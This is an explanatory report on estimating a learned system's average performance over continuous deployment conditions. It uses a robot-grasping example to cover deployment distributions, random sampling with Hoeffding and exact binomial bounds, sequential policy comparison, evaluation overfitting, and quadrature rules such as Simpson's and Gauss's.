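# Estimating a learned system's average performance over a continuous range of deployment conditions

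## The average being estimated and the terms it needs

A learned system gets its behaviour from training on data, not from rules written by a programmer. Examples include image classifiers, language models and robot policies (programs that turn a robot's camera images into movements). Before deploying such a system, its makers usually want to know how well it will perform on average in the conditions where it will run. Those conditions, such as daylight, camera position and table height, vary continuously, so nobody can test all of them. The makers have to estimate the average from a few tests and some reasoning about the untested conditions. Mathematically, this means estimating an integral from a handful of function values, a problem much older than machine learning. Numerical analysts call it quadrature when the estimate is a weighted sum of values at chosen points. The usual alternative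 is random sampling.

The running example is a robot arm that uses camera images to grasp objects from a table while the table height, light and camera angle vary. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on real hardware in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*. They further trained an off-the-shelf policy on three tabletop tasks, then varied the object's position, the table height and the camera viewpoint while holding the light constant. Covering every valid combination took 2,331 trials at about a minute each, or some 39 hours, even with only three heights and three viewpoints. Most studies report success rates from a small number of trials, such as 20 to 40, according to Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*.

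### Conditions, scores and weights

A condition $x$ is one setting of the circumstances in which the system runs. For the grasping robot it is a list of three numbers, say a table at 75 cm, light of 300 lux and a camera tilted by 40 degrees. The performance function $f(x)$ gives the system's expected score under condition $x$. If each run counts as a success or failure, $f(x)$ is the robot's success rate over indefinitely many grasps under that condition. Scores can also include partial credit, which Liao and colleagues gave for getting near the block or touching it. All scores here lie between 0 and 1.

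The deployment distribution $p(x)$ describes how often each condition will occur in use. A test point is a condition at which someone actually runs and scores the system, and the budget is the number of runs the tester can afford. Average performance is then

$$\mu = \int f(x)\,p(x)\,dx .$$

The integral multiplies the expected score at each condition by how common that condition is, and adds up the products over all conditions. It is an integral and not an ordinary sum because the conditions form a continuum. For the same reason, $p(x)$ is a density. No exact table height has a positive probability, but a range such as 74 to 76 cm does, and $p(x)$ integrates to 1 over the whole range of conditions. Badithela and colleagues write the same quantity as an expectation, the mean outcome when the environment is drawn at random from the deployment distribution.

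The average therefore depends on both the robot and its workplace. If the arm is moved from a bright laboratory to a dim warehouse, $p(x)$ changes, so $\mu$ changes too, even though the robot is the same.

### Noise, and differences between conditions

Two runs under the same condition can end differently, for example because the gripper slips in one and holds in the other, or because the policy picks its movements partly at random. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) attributes the uncertainty in a robot's results to either the initial set-up of the environment or the robot's choice of actions. This report uses *noise* to mean the variation between repeated runs under one condition. Noise does not include differences in $f(x)$ between conditions, which repeating runs under one condition does not reduce.

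Suppose the light is bright for half of the robot's working hours and dim for the other half, and nothing else varies. The robot succeeds in 90% of grasps in bright light and 30% in dim light, so its average performance is 0.6. A tester who arrives while the light is bright and runs ten grasps will see about nine succeed. An estimate of 0.9 from those grasps is too high by 0.3, which is more than three times its textbook standard error of $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1/10}$, or about 0.09. Running a thousand more grasps in the same light would shrink the standard error but leave the estimate near 0.9.

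Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges*, give the general formula. If a tester draws $K$ conditions at random and makes $J$ runs in each, the variance of the resulting average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + B/J}{K},$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of $f(x)$ across conditions and $B$ is the noise variance of a single run, averaged over conditions. In the two-light example $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is 0.09 and $B$ is 0.15. Ten grasps in one randomly drawn light give a variance of 0.105, hence a typical error of about 0.32. One grasp in each of ten independently drawn lights gives 0.024, a typical error of about 0.15. The number of grasps is the same and the error is less than half. More repeats shrink only the second term, so with a single condition the typical error can never fall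 below 0.30.

The effect was large when Gläßer and colleagues had two robots in two laboratories open the doors and drawers of randomly assembled shelves. One of them, Boston Dynamics' Spot, opened 65% of drawers on one subset of layouts and 100% on another. Over all the layouts tested, Spot led the other robot, a Stretch 3, by 88% to 64%, but Spot's 65% was lower than the 70.7% that the Stretch 3 reached on its best subset. The subsets were small (Spot was tested on only six drawer layouts in total), and a few layouts were enough to reverse the ranking.

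The same arithmetic applies to language models, with questions in place of conditions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers a case where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 over the questions. Asking every question twice instead of once removes a third of the variance of the average score. Asking six times removes five ninths, and no number of repeats can remove more than two thirds. Miller also warns against putting all the repeated answers into the standard-error formula as though each were an independent draw, which is the mistake that produced the 0.09 above. The spread among reruns is not a substitute for the standard error either, because rerunning a fixed set of questions never shows the variation that comes from the choice of questions, as Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*.

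Repeats help more when a tester compares two systems on the same questions. The same questions tend to be hard for similar models, so much of the difficulty cancels when the tester subtracts one score from the other. Wang finds, over a large number of model pairs, that noise is typically the larger part of what remains. This cancellation does not happen when a tester estimates a single system's average.

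The amount of noise depends on the machine. Liao and colleagues saw consistent behaviour when they repeated trials at fixed settings, and treated their policy's randomness as negligible. For a robot like that, a second run under the same condition adds almost no information. They still list leftover randomness and inconsistent scoring among the possible reasons their predictions of the robot's scores never became exact.

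### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Someone who asks how well the robot performs may mean its average score, its worst-case score, its probability of failing to meet some threshold, or its performance under each condition. The table below uses invented figures for a robot that encounters only five conditions.

| Condition | Table | Light | Camera | Probability | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
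| A | standard | bright | straight | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| B | standard | dim | straight | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| C | high | bright | straight | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| D | standard | bright | tilted | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| E | high | dim | tilted | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The average performance weights each success rate by the probability of its condition: 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.83. A tester who weighted all conditions equally would report the plain mean of the last column, 0.67, which understates the average performance in use.

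The worst-case score is 0.10, the success rate under condition E. *AI Evaluation* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) compares the formulas for the average and the worst case. The average weights each expected score by a probability, while the worst case takes the minimum and uses no probabilities. If E became ten times rarer and the probability it lost went to A, the average would rise to 0.87 and the worst-case score would stay at 0.10.

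The third quantity is the probability that the robot meets a condition under which its success rate falls below a threshold. If the buyer requires at least 0.70, conditions D and E fall short, so this probability is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. The chance that a grasp fails is a different quantity, 1 − 0.83 = 0.17, and the two are close here only by coincidence. A robot that succeeded 83% of the time under all five conditions would have the same average and the same chance of a failed grasp, but most buyers would prefer it because it would never fall below the threshold and its worst-case score would be 0.83. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) bounds the whole distribution of a policy's scores because a policy can have a high expected reward and still have a long tail of low scores.

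A failure probability is also an average, but of a different function. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the expectation of a quantity that equals 1 when the system violates its safety requirement and 0 otherwise. If the requirement is that the grasp succeeds, the failure probability is one minus the average success rate. If the requirement is instead a success rate of at least 0.70, the tester has to know $f(x)$ well enough to tell whether it meets that threshold, and one run that ends in success or failure cannot settle that. The function to average also jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, even where the success rate changes gradually.

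Corso and colleagues distinguish this estimate from two kinds of search, one for any failure and one for the most likely failure. In the table, either D or E would satisfy the first search. Only D, at probability 0.10, would satisfy the second, although E is the worst condition.

The full map is the entire last column, and the other three quantities follow from it once the probabilities are known. *CUBICS* (2026) includes a similar small synthetic example, in which rain or no rain, two levels of wind, and day or night combine into eight situations, each with its own failure probability. Liao and colleagues also set out to estimate the map, with a limit of 100 trials per task. They call a single success rate an oversimplification, partly because it doesn't show where the robot needs more training. But an accurate map requires more than an accurate average. An estimate that is 0.1 too high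 over half of the conditions, by probability, and 0.1 too low over the other half gives a poor map but exactly the right average. Someone who needs only the average may therefore be able to estimate it with fewer trials.

### What a score can tell about its neighbours

With five conditions, 250 grasps, fifty in each, would be enough to estimate all four quantities to within a modest error. But table height varies continuously, so there are always untested heights between any two tested ones. How well we can estimate performance at those heights from the tested ones depends on how fast $f$ can change.

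The Lipschitz constant measures this as the largest rate at which a function can change per unit of distance between conditions. Suppose the robot's success rate never changes by more than 0.02 per centimetre of table height. Then a success rate of 0.90 at 75 cm guarantees at least 0.80 at 80 cm. If the constant were 0.2 per centimetre, the rate at 80 cm could be anywhere between 0 and 1. A function with a sudden jump, such as a success rate that collapses at the exact angle where the gripper blocks the camera's view, has no finite Lipschitz constant. When several conditions vary together, distance also needs a common scale, so somebody has to decide how many lux equal one centimetre.

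The dimension of a condition is how many numbers it takes to describe it. The grasping robot's conditions have three. Liao and colleagues' conditions have four, since the object's position on the table takes two. The count depends on the choice of description as well as on the scene. Describing a condition by the camera's image takes 921,600 numbers if the image is in colour and measures 640 by 480 pixels.

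Estimating performance under untested conditions from a few scores requires an assumption about $f$. Suppose a tester picks twenty table heights in advance and finds a success rate of 0.9 at each. A function equal to 0.9 everywhere fits these results. So does a function that equals 0.9 at those twenty heights and 0 at all others, but its average is 0, because twenty isolated heights have zero probability under a continuous distribution. The second function is absurd as a description of a robot arm, but since it matches every score, we can reject it only by relying on a prior belief about how robot arms behave.

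*On Some Integrated Approaches to Inference* (2012) divides information about a function into data, which are fairly objective, and the assumptions one brings to it, which are in most cases subjective. In the theory of numerical integration, the assumption is part of the definition of error. Novak (2014), in *Some Results on the Complexity of Numerical Integration*, first fixes a class of functions and then asks for the smallest number of function values that guarantees an error of at most $\varepsilon$ for every function in the class. The question of how many tests are enough therefore has no answer until someone names the class.

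With random sampling, the confidence intervals of Badithela and colleagues require only independent draws from the deployment distribution and scores between 0 and 1, with no assumptions about the shape of $f$. They cover only the average, not the score at any particular untested table height. A tester who wants to choose the points, or to predict the scores between them, has to assume more, for instance that $f$ changes slowly or that only a few variables matter. Twenty scores cannot establish such an assumption, though they can refute it if the scores at two neighbouring heights differ too much.

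## The deployment distribution and random sampling from it

Someone has to specify the deployment distribution before a tester can draw conditions from it. For the grasping robot, this means deciding how often the table will be high, how often the light will be dim, and how often both will happen together. The figures can come from logs of past use, people who know the workplace, or a declared operating domain (the range of conditions for which the maker approves the system). Testers who have none of these often use the uniform distribution, which gives every condition in a range the same density.

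### Logs, experts and declared limits

Logs record real use, but their value depends on what triggers an entry. Suppose the robot's software stores the table height, light and camera angle only when a grasp fails. In the invented example with five conditions, condition E (high table, dim light, tilted camera) makes up 5% of grasps but 26% of failures. A tester who treated the failure log as a sample from $p(x)$ would estimate the average performance at 0.60, when it is 0.83.

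*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes this difficulty for self-driving cars. It is a position paper that argues from public reporting schemes and adds no measurements. California required companies testing autonomous vehicles on its roads to report their mileage and their disengagements, the times when the automated system stopped driving. Each company chose its own vehicles and routes, so its disengagement rate reflected where it drove as well as how well the car drove. The reports also left out private roads, simulation and some testing outside the state. Federal crash reports count crashes but not the miles driven, so a larger fleet will tend to report more crashes even if its cars are no worse.

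Such counts lack exposure, meaning the number of opportunities for the event to occur. Lin and colleagues advise evaluators to state the claim before deciding what to log, because unrecorded exposure data may be impossible to recover later. For the robot, that means storing the conditions of successful grasps as well as failed ones, or at least of a random sample of all grasps. They also point out that the operator usually has the most complete logs and an interest in the result. They would not exclude operators for that reason, but they ask for open definitions and, where feasible, independent replication.

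Experts can fill gaps in the logs, but it is hard to judge how often conditions occur together. In the five-condition example, the light is dim for 30% of grasps, the table is high for 25% and the camera is tilted for 15%. A warehouse manager might know all three figures exactly, but multiplying them as if the three varied independently gives about 1% for condition E, less than a quarter of its true share.

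A declared operating domain determines which conditions $p(x)$ covers, but not how probability is distributed among them. A robot's average performance can differ considerably between two warehouses whose tables are all between 60 and 90 cm high, if the heights are distributed differently within that range. Lin and colleagues treat the domain as part of the claim, so extending a result to conditions outside it requires further evidence.

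An advantage of random sampling is that it requires only draws from the deployment distribution $p(x)$, not a formula for it. For example, a tester who visits the warehouse at randomly chosen working minutes and runs the robot under the conditions at that moment is sampling from $p(x)$.

### The argument for a uniform default

An argument for the uniform distribution that goes beyond convenience comes from robustness analysis, which studies whether a control system still works when its physical parameters differ from their assumed values. Engineers often know only a range for each parameter, so the possible parameter values form a box. Bai, Tempo and Fu, in *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis*, point out that a failure probability is meaningless unless the distribution is specified. If the system fails in only one part of the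 box, a distribution that avoids that part gives a failure probability of 0, and one confined to it gives 1. They propose two criteria for a reasonable choice and argue that the uniform distribution is optimal under both.

One criterion for a sampling distribution is how well it estimates the volume of the bad region in the worst case. Suppose the region fills 10% of the box, in an unknown location. A tester who samples uniformly from only the left half will estimate 20% if the region lies entirely in that half, and 0 if it lies entirely in the other. Sampling uniformly from the whole box gives 10% wherever the region lies. Bai and colleagues prove more generally that, across bad regions of the same volume, no other distribution has a lower maximum estimate or a higher minimum estimate. They require only that the distributions have densities and that the performance function is measurable,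 a very weak condition. But they concede that the best distribution under this criterion is whichever one defines "volume". If we measured the size of a region by how often the robot will encounter it, the best distribution would be $p(x)$, by the same theorem.

Under the other criterion, the tester wants to find, with a set confidence, a condition whose score is within $\varepsilon$ of the worst, for every performance function with a given Lipschitz constant. A uniform density needs the fewest tests, because the worst condition may lie exactly where the sampling density is lowest, and a uniform density has no low spot. This theorem also requires the performance function and the competing densities to be Lipschitz, and $\varepsilon$ to be no larger than the amount by which the competing density dips below the uniform one. The proof treats the neighbourhood of the worst condition as equally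 large everywhere, which is not true at the edges of the box, so the result holds only if one neglects edge effects. Even with uniform sampling, the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Because the theorem is about finding the worst condition, it gives no reason to average over a uniform distribution.

An earlier result by Barmish and Lagoa, which Bai and colleagues summarise, shows that the uniform distribution gives the lowest probability of good performance within a certain class of distributions. Sampling uniformly therefore gives a pessimistic estimate, which is closer to what a cautious tester wants. In this class, the parameters vary independently, and each has a density that is symmetric about the centre of its range and never rises away from it. The result also requires the region of good performance to be convex and symmetric about the centre, and Bai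 and colleagues note that it generally is not.

Without those conditions, a uniform default can make the estimate too low or too high. In the five-condition example, it gave 0.67 instead of 0.83 because the robot did worst under rare conditions. If a robot did worst under the most common condition, equal weights could make the estimate too high. The result also depends on the scale on which the distribution is uniform. If the light ranges from 10 to 1,000 lux, a distribution uniform in lux puts 9% of the tests below 100 lux, while one uniform in the logarithm of lux puts half of them there.

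### How far a wrong distribution can move the average

Suppose the tester samples from a distribution $q(x)$ while the robot meets conditions according to $p(x)$. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the two averages satisfy

$$\left|\int f(x)\,q(x)\,dx-\int f(x)\,p(x)\,dx\right| \le \mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\frac12\int |p(x)-q(x)|\,dx .$$

The quantity on the right is the total variation distance, the amount of probability that must be moved to turn $p$ into $q$. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no conditions in common. The bound follows from writing the difference between the averages as $\int f(x)\,(q(x)-p(x))\,dx$. Some conditions have more probability under $q$ than under $p$, and their total excess is $\mathrm{TV}(p,q)$. Others have less, and their total shortfall is the same because both densities integrate to 1. The difference is largest in size when $f$ is 1 wherever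 there is an excess and 0 wherever there is a shortfall, or the reverse, and its size is then exactly $\mathrm{TV}(p,q)$.

In the five-condition example, equal weights of 0.20 lower the weight of condition A by 0.20 and B by 0.05, leave C unchanged, and raise D by 0.10 and E by 0.15. The total variation distance is therefore 0.25. The actual error, 0.83 − 0.67 = 0.16, is smaller because the robot still succeeds in some grasps under D and E. The error would reach the full 0.25 if the robot always succeeded under A and B and always failed under D and E.

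Drawing more tests from $q$ does not reduce this error. If the tester's guess is within a distance of 0.1 of the true distribution, the estimated average may still be off by 0.1 after a million grasps. Storing each score with its condition helps, because the tester can then reweight the scores when better estimates of $p(x)$ arrive, provided the tests covered all the conditions that matter.

The bound can also be far too pessimistic, because it ignores how similar two conditions are. If one workplace has its table at exactly 75 cm and another at exactly 76 cm, the distance between the two distributions is 1 and the bound is useless. Under the smoothness assumption that the success rate changes by at most 0.02 per centimetre, the averages differ by at most 0.02.

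### Detecting a rise in failures from the conditions alone

Conditions in the warehouse may change after testing. A light meter and a camera can easily record the new conditions, but scoring the robot under them takes more runs. In *Learning to Test*, Zheng, Deng and colleagues (2026) ask whether the conditions alone are enough to detect that a system's violation rate has risen above a permitted limit. A violation is a run that crosses a safety threshold, such as a pendulum swinging too far. Their method uses conditions and outcomes from a baseline period, but only conditions from deployment.

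They first train a neural network to compress each condition into a few numbers that help to reconstruct how the system behaved, with an extra penalty for understating dangerous behaviour. They then record how these numbers are distributed among safe baseline runs, $R_0$, and among violating ones, $R_1$. If both distributions stay the same in deployment, the compressed deployment conditions follow the mixture

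$$Q=(1-\pi)\,R_0+\pi R_1,$$

where $\pi$ is the new violation rate. The test measures the distance between the observed distribution and a reference mixture in which $\pi$ is half the permitted limit. It signals an alarm when that distance is larger than the distances in nearly all simulated samples whose violation rate is within the limit.

This approach assumes that $R_0$ and $R_1$ stay the same. A new warehouse may cause more failures than the old one, but its failures must look like the old failures after the network compresses them. Glare from a steel table absent from the baseline data could break this assumption. The tester cannot check the assumption during deployment, because sorting the new conditions into safe and violating ones requires the missing outcomes.

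Zheng and colleagues also prove that some assumption linking the two periods is necessary. Two systems can behave identically under every baseline condition and differently under new ones. If new conditions make up a larger share of deployment than the permitted violation rate, one system may be within the limit and the other beyond it while the tester sees the same data from both. They further show that if the true rate is at least half the limit, the decision stays correct despite a breach of their own assumption, as long as the drift in $R_0$ and $R_1$ is smaller than the margin between the true rate and the limit.

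The experiments used two simulated mechanical systems and a benchmark of 12,852 simulated power-grid runs. The method's false-alarm rate was between 10% and 14%, against a target of 10%, and it missed at most 2% of the real rises at the shifts chosen for comparison. A simpler test that reacts to any change in the conditions gave a false alarm every time on the two mechanical systems. On the power-grid data, the experimenters changed only the proportion of unstable runs, which guaranteed that the assumption held. None of the systems was a learned policy. Zheng and colleagues still regard counting violations in simulated deployment runs as the reference method when simulating those runs is practical.

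### Averaging randomly drawn tests

Random sampling, also called Monte Carlo, applies this direct approach to real runs. The tester draws $n$ conditions independently from $p(x)$, runs the robot once under each, and averages the scores $Y_1,\dots,Y_n$:

$$\hat\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}Y_i .$$

The draw selects condition $x$ with density $p(x)$, and the expected score there is $f(x)$, so each $Y_i$ has expected value $\int f(x)\,p(x)\,dx=\mu$. Their average has the same expected value, which makes it an unbiased estimate of $\mu$. If many testers repeated the procedure, their estimates would centre on the true average, whether each ran ten tests or a thousand.

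The spread of those estimates does depend on $n$. With one run per condition, the variance formula of Gläßer and colleagues reduces to $(\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+B)/n$, so the typical error is proportional to $1/\sqrt n$. For the robot with an average of 0.83, the numerator is 0.83 × 0.17, or about 0.141. The typical error is then 0.038 with a hundred grasps and 0.019 with four hundred. Halving the error takes four times as many tests, and gaining one more decimal place of accuracy takes a hundred times as many.

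A tester who wants a guarantee can use Hoeffding's inequality, a result from 1963 for independent scores between 0 and 1:

$$P\big(|\hat\mu-\mu|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to an acceptable error probability $\delta$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n\ge\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are 0.05, so $n$ must be at least 200 × ln 40 = 737.8, which means 738 tests. Bai and colleagues use the same formula, which they call the Chernoff bound, for outcomes that are either 0 or 1. At the one minute per test that Liao and colleagues reported for their robot, 738 tests take a little over 12 hours.

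| Largest error | Tests for 95% confidence | Tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 185 | 265 |
| 0.05 | 738 | 1,060 |
| 0.025 | 2,952 | 4,239 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 26,492 |

Raising the confidence level takes fewer extra tests than improving accuracy. Moving from 95% to 99% confidence increases the number of tests by less than half, while halving the allowed error quadruples it.

The required number of tests does not depend on the dimension of the conditions. The tester needs 738 tests whether a condition consists of three numbers or the 921,600 values in a camera image, because Hoeffding's inequality concerns only the scores, and each test yields one score between 0 and 1. For the same reason, the scores need not vary smoothly with the conditions. Random sampling would even give the correct average of 0 for the robot that succeeds only at twenty particular table heights, because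 heights drawn from a continuous distribution will almost surely miss all twenty.

The figure of 738 tests is conservative because the inequality must hold for every possible distribution of scores, including an even split between successes and failures. For the same margin and confidence, the usual normal approximation gives about 217 tests if the true success rate is 0.83, and 385 even if it is 0.5. Although 738 tests are ample for estimating the average, they would probably include no example of a failure that occurs once in 10,000 grasps.

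### Guarantees from fifty runs

Few robot laboratories run 738 trials per task, so they need bounds that are as tight as possible. For success-or-failure results, *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* revived a little-used textbook bound in 2024. Both this bound and the standard one, Clopper–Pearson, start from the success rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would have had only a 5% chance. Any lower rate would make the result even less likely, so that rate serves as a lower bound with 95% confidence. Because successes come in whole numbers, the Clopper–Pearson bound exceeds its stated confidence. The revived bound corrects this by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes. This makes the bound as tight as possible, although two testers with identical results will get slightly different bounds.

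The experimenters tested the method on a policy that had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. They placed new objects on the table and ran 50 trials in each of two settings. With no other red object in view, the robot succeeded 38 times, and the lower bound on its success rate was 0.641. With a second red object in view, it succeeded four times, and the bound was 0.035. A one-sided Hoeffding bound for the first setting would have been about 0.59, so only the tighter bound would support a claim that the policy meets a buyer's 60% requirement there.

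In simulation, the team could check the bounds against nearly exact success rates. For each of five tasks, they computed 100 bounds, each from 40 runs, and 90% to 97% of the bounds held, compared with a stated confidence of 95%. The raw average of 40 runs overestimates the success rate about half the time.

The ice-pouring trials also show how little a bound for one distribution implies about another. The observed success rate fell from 76% in the first setting to 8% in the second. The two settings have no scene in common, so the total variation distance between them is 1. The bound for the first setting was calculated correctly, but it applied only to scenes like those in which the robot had run.

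All these bounds require scores that are independent and come from one unchanging distribution. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* lists two common violations. Conditions may drift between runs, for instance as daylight fades during evening tests, or evaluators may keep running trials until the results look good enough. The remedy for both is to fix the number of runs and the rule for drawing the starting conditions in a written plan before the first trial.

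### Comparing two policies and stopping early

Fixing the number of runs in advance leads to unnecessary trials when the answer becomes clear early. *Beyond Binary Success* introduced N-SCORE in 2026, a method that lets the tester check the results after every trial and stop once there is enough evidence. N-SCORE tests whether a new policy has a higher average score than an old one, which is a narrower question than how large the average is.

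The tester starts with an evidence value $X_0=1$. In each round both policies run once and receive scores between 0 and 1, $r_{1}$ for the new policy and $r_{0}$ for the old. The evidence then changes to

$$X_{n+1}=\big(1+\xi\,(r_{1}-r_{0})\big)\,X_n ,$$

where $\xi$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the method chooses from earlier rounds only. If the evidence reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for an error rate of 5%, the tester stops and declares the new policy better. With $\xi$ held at 0.5, a round in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies the evidence by 1.5, a round in which only the old one succeeds halves it, and a tie leaves it unchanged. Eight wins without a loss are then enough.

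If the new policy is no better, the expected value of the evidence never rises from one round to the next. By Ville's inequality, the evidence then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. The tester can therefore check after every round and still have at most a 5% chance of wrongly declaring the new policy better. As with the fixed-sample bounds, the rounds must be independent draws under unchanged conditions.

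The team replayed data from an earlier study that compared a policy that was pretrained and then fine-tuned with one trained from scratch for a single task. The data covered five simulated tasks, with up to 200 runs per policy on each, and five hardware tasks, with up to 50. Using partial-credit scores, N-SCORE used 598 of the 2,000 simulated runs and 286 of the 500 hardware runs. It reached no decision on one task in each group and used all the runs available for that task, so the other four simulated tasks took only 198 runs in total.

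Most of this saving came from stopping early and from the richer scores, and little from N-SCORE itself. An older sequential method, WSR, needed 604 simulated runs and only 260 hardware runs on the same partial-credit data. When the team reduced each run to success or failure, the best method, STEP, needed 1,280 simulated runs and 376 hardware runs. N-SCORE had a clearer advantage on RoboArena, a collection of crowd-sourced robot evaluations with continuous scores. It distinguished all four policies in 1,419 trials, while WSR used 1,881 and still could not separate two of them. A policy can earn more credit for half-finished grasps without completing more grasps, so a decision based on partial credit doesn't establish a higher success rate.

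### Why the test conditions should be new each time

Even a well-chosen random sample stops giving a reliable estimate if developers can practise on it. Suppose a developer builds 100 variants of the grasping policy, each with a true average of 0.80, and runs every variant once at the same 25 published test points. If the variants' results are independent, there is a 94% chance that at least one succeeds in 24 or more of the 25 grasps. The developer submits that variant with a score of at least 0.96, although its true average is 0.80. The buyer cannot apply Hoeffding's inequality to this score, because the developer chose the variant after seeing its results at those points.

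Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues made this case in 2011 for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*. Researchers in that field often tested new methods on a single public simulator, such as Mountain Car, in which a simulated car has to get up a hill. Developers could run the simulator as often as they liked, so little about the test was unknown to them. In the extreme case, a program that contained the known best solution would beat every program that had to learn one. Whiteson and colleagues stress that the bias is usually unintentional. Researchers adjust their settings until the results improve, and the settings become tailored to that particular test.

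Whiteson and colleagues' remedy is to define a distribution $p(x)$ over environments and draw new ones for the test after the developer has submitted the system. In the open version, everyone knows the distribution and may practise on as many draws from it as they like. Tuning a robot to the whole of $p(x)$ is harmless as long as $p(x)$ describes the real workplace, because that is what the buyer wants the robot to handle. When $p(x)$ is only a rough guess, as with the winds that a robot helicopter will meet, they prefer a secret version in which developers see a few sample environments but never learn the distribution. A trusted third party must keep the secret, which they consider feasible for a competition but probably not for comparisons over many years.

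Whiteson and colleagues tried the open version on randomly altered copies of three standard tasks, in which the range of the sensor readings varied greatly from copy to copy. One learning method adapted to the range as it ran, another used a single range wide enough for every copy, and a third received the correct range each time. For each method they tried 3,024 configurations on 25 copies, picked the best, and ran it once on each of 100 new copies. The adaptive method clearly beat the wide-range method and roughly matched the one that received the correct range. With a single public copy, a developer could have set the right range by hand, and adapting would have shown no benefit. The researchers acknowledge that they designed the distribution to favour the adaptive method. The experiment demonstrates the procedure, but they did not measure how much a tuned program's score drops between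 familiar and new environments.

Drawing a new sample requires extra runs, because every system must be tested on the new conditions. A tester can reuse one secret random sample for several systems if their developers finish them all before seeing any results. To keep the error within 0.05 for 100 such systems at once, with 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires 1,659 tests per system, compared with 738 for a single system. This guarantee no longer applies once a developer has seen the scores and revised the system. If a fixed rule places the test points, a developer who knows the rule and the range of each condition can predict them before any testing.

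## Quadrature with chosen test points

A fixed rule for placing test points gives up the secrecy of a random sample, but it can require far fewer conditions. The rule consists of points $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and weights $w_1,\dots,w_n$, and it estimates the average performance as

$$\hat\mu=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,f(x_i).$$

Random sampling has the same form, with randomly drawn points and a weight of $1/n$ for each. A tester who chooses the points and weights deliberately can make errors from different parts of the range cancel, but only for certain classes of performance function.

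### Two points instead of several hundred

Suppose that only the light varies for the grasping robot, on a scale from 0 (fully lit) to 1 (dark), and that all values are equally likely. The robot's success rate is $f(x)=1-x^2$, so it falls slowly at first and reaches 0 in the dark. The true average is

$$\int_0^1 (1-x^2)\,dx = 1-\tfrac13=\tfrac23 .$$

Simpson's rule puts test points at 0, 1/2 and 1, with weights of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The success rates there are 1, 0.75 and 0, and the weighted sum is 1/6 + 1/2 + 0 = 2/3. Gauss's two-point rule puts them at $\tfrac12\pm\tfrac{1}{2\sqrt3}$, or about 0.211 and 0.789, with equal weights. The success rates there are about 0.955 and 0.378, and their mean is again exactly 2/3.

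Both rules work because of polynomial exactness. The average of a sum of terms is the sum of their averages, and a weighted sum of function values behaves in the same way. A rule that gives the right average for $1$, $x$, $x^2$ and $x^3$ therefore gives it for every polynomial up to degree 3, including $1-x^2$. For a uniform distribution on 0 to 1, this means

$$\sum w_i=1,\qquad \sum w_i x_i=\tfrac12,\qquad \sum w_i x_i^2=\tfrac13,\qquad \sum w_i x_i^3=\tfrac14 .$$

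Gauss's rule has two points and two weights, and these four unknowns solve the four equations that make the rule exact for $1$, $x$, $x^2$ and $x^3$. Simpson's rule fixes its points in advance, so its three weights can solve only the first three equations, but the fourth also holds because the rule is symmetric about 1/2. Neither rule is exact for $x^4$, whose average is 0.2. Simpson's rule gives 0.208 and Gauss's gives 0.194.

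Random testing would need 889 draws to come close to this, with a typical error of 0.01, if the tester could measure the exact success rate at each randomly drawn light level. This number follows from the variance of those rates, which is 4/45. Being within 0.01 with 95% confidence would take about 3,400 draws.

The tester can't observe a success rate directly, only whether each grasp succeeds or fails, and so has to repeat grasps at each chosen point. With one grasp per random condition, a typical error of 0.01 takes 2,222 grasps. With Gauss's two points and the grasps split equally between them, it takes 1,389, because choosing the points removes the variance between conditions but not the noise in individual grasps. Simpson's rule takes 1,250 grasps if the tester divides them in proportion to the weights, but 2,500 if each point gets a third, which is worse than random sampling. Using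 two or three chosen points saves a lot of testing only when scores have little noise, or when preparing a new condition takes much more time or money than another grasp.

The accuracy of these rules also depends on the shape of the curve. Both are exact for polynomials up to degree 3, but that doesn't guarantee accuracy on a curve that drops sharply at one end. For example, a robot that works well until it is almost dark might have a success rate of $1-x^{20}$, which averages 0.952. Simpson's rule gives 0.833 because it puts a sixth of the weight on complete darkness. Gauss's rule gives 0.996 because neither of its points is near the drop.

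### The smallest error anyone can guarantee in one dimension

A tester who doubts that the success rate follows a cubic polynomial may still be willing to assume a limit on how fast it changes. Let $f$ have Lipschitz constant $L$, with $x$ uniform on 0 to 1. Divide the range into $n$ equal cells, test at the midpoint of each, and take the plain mean of the scores. Within a cell, $f(x)$ differs from the score at the midpoint $x_i$ by at most $L|x-x_i|$, so the cell contributes an error of at most

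$$2\int_0^{1/(2n)} L\,t\,dt=\frac{L}{4n^2}.$$

Adding up the $n$ cells gives a largest possible error of $L/(4n)$.

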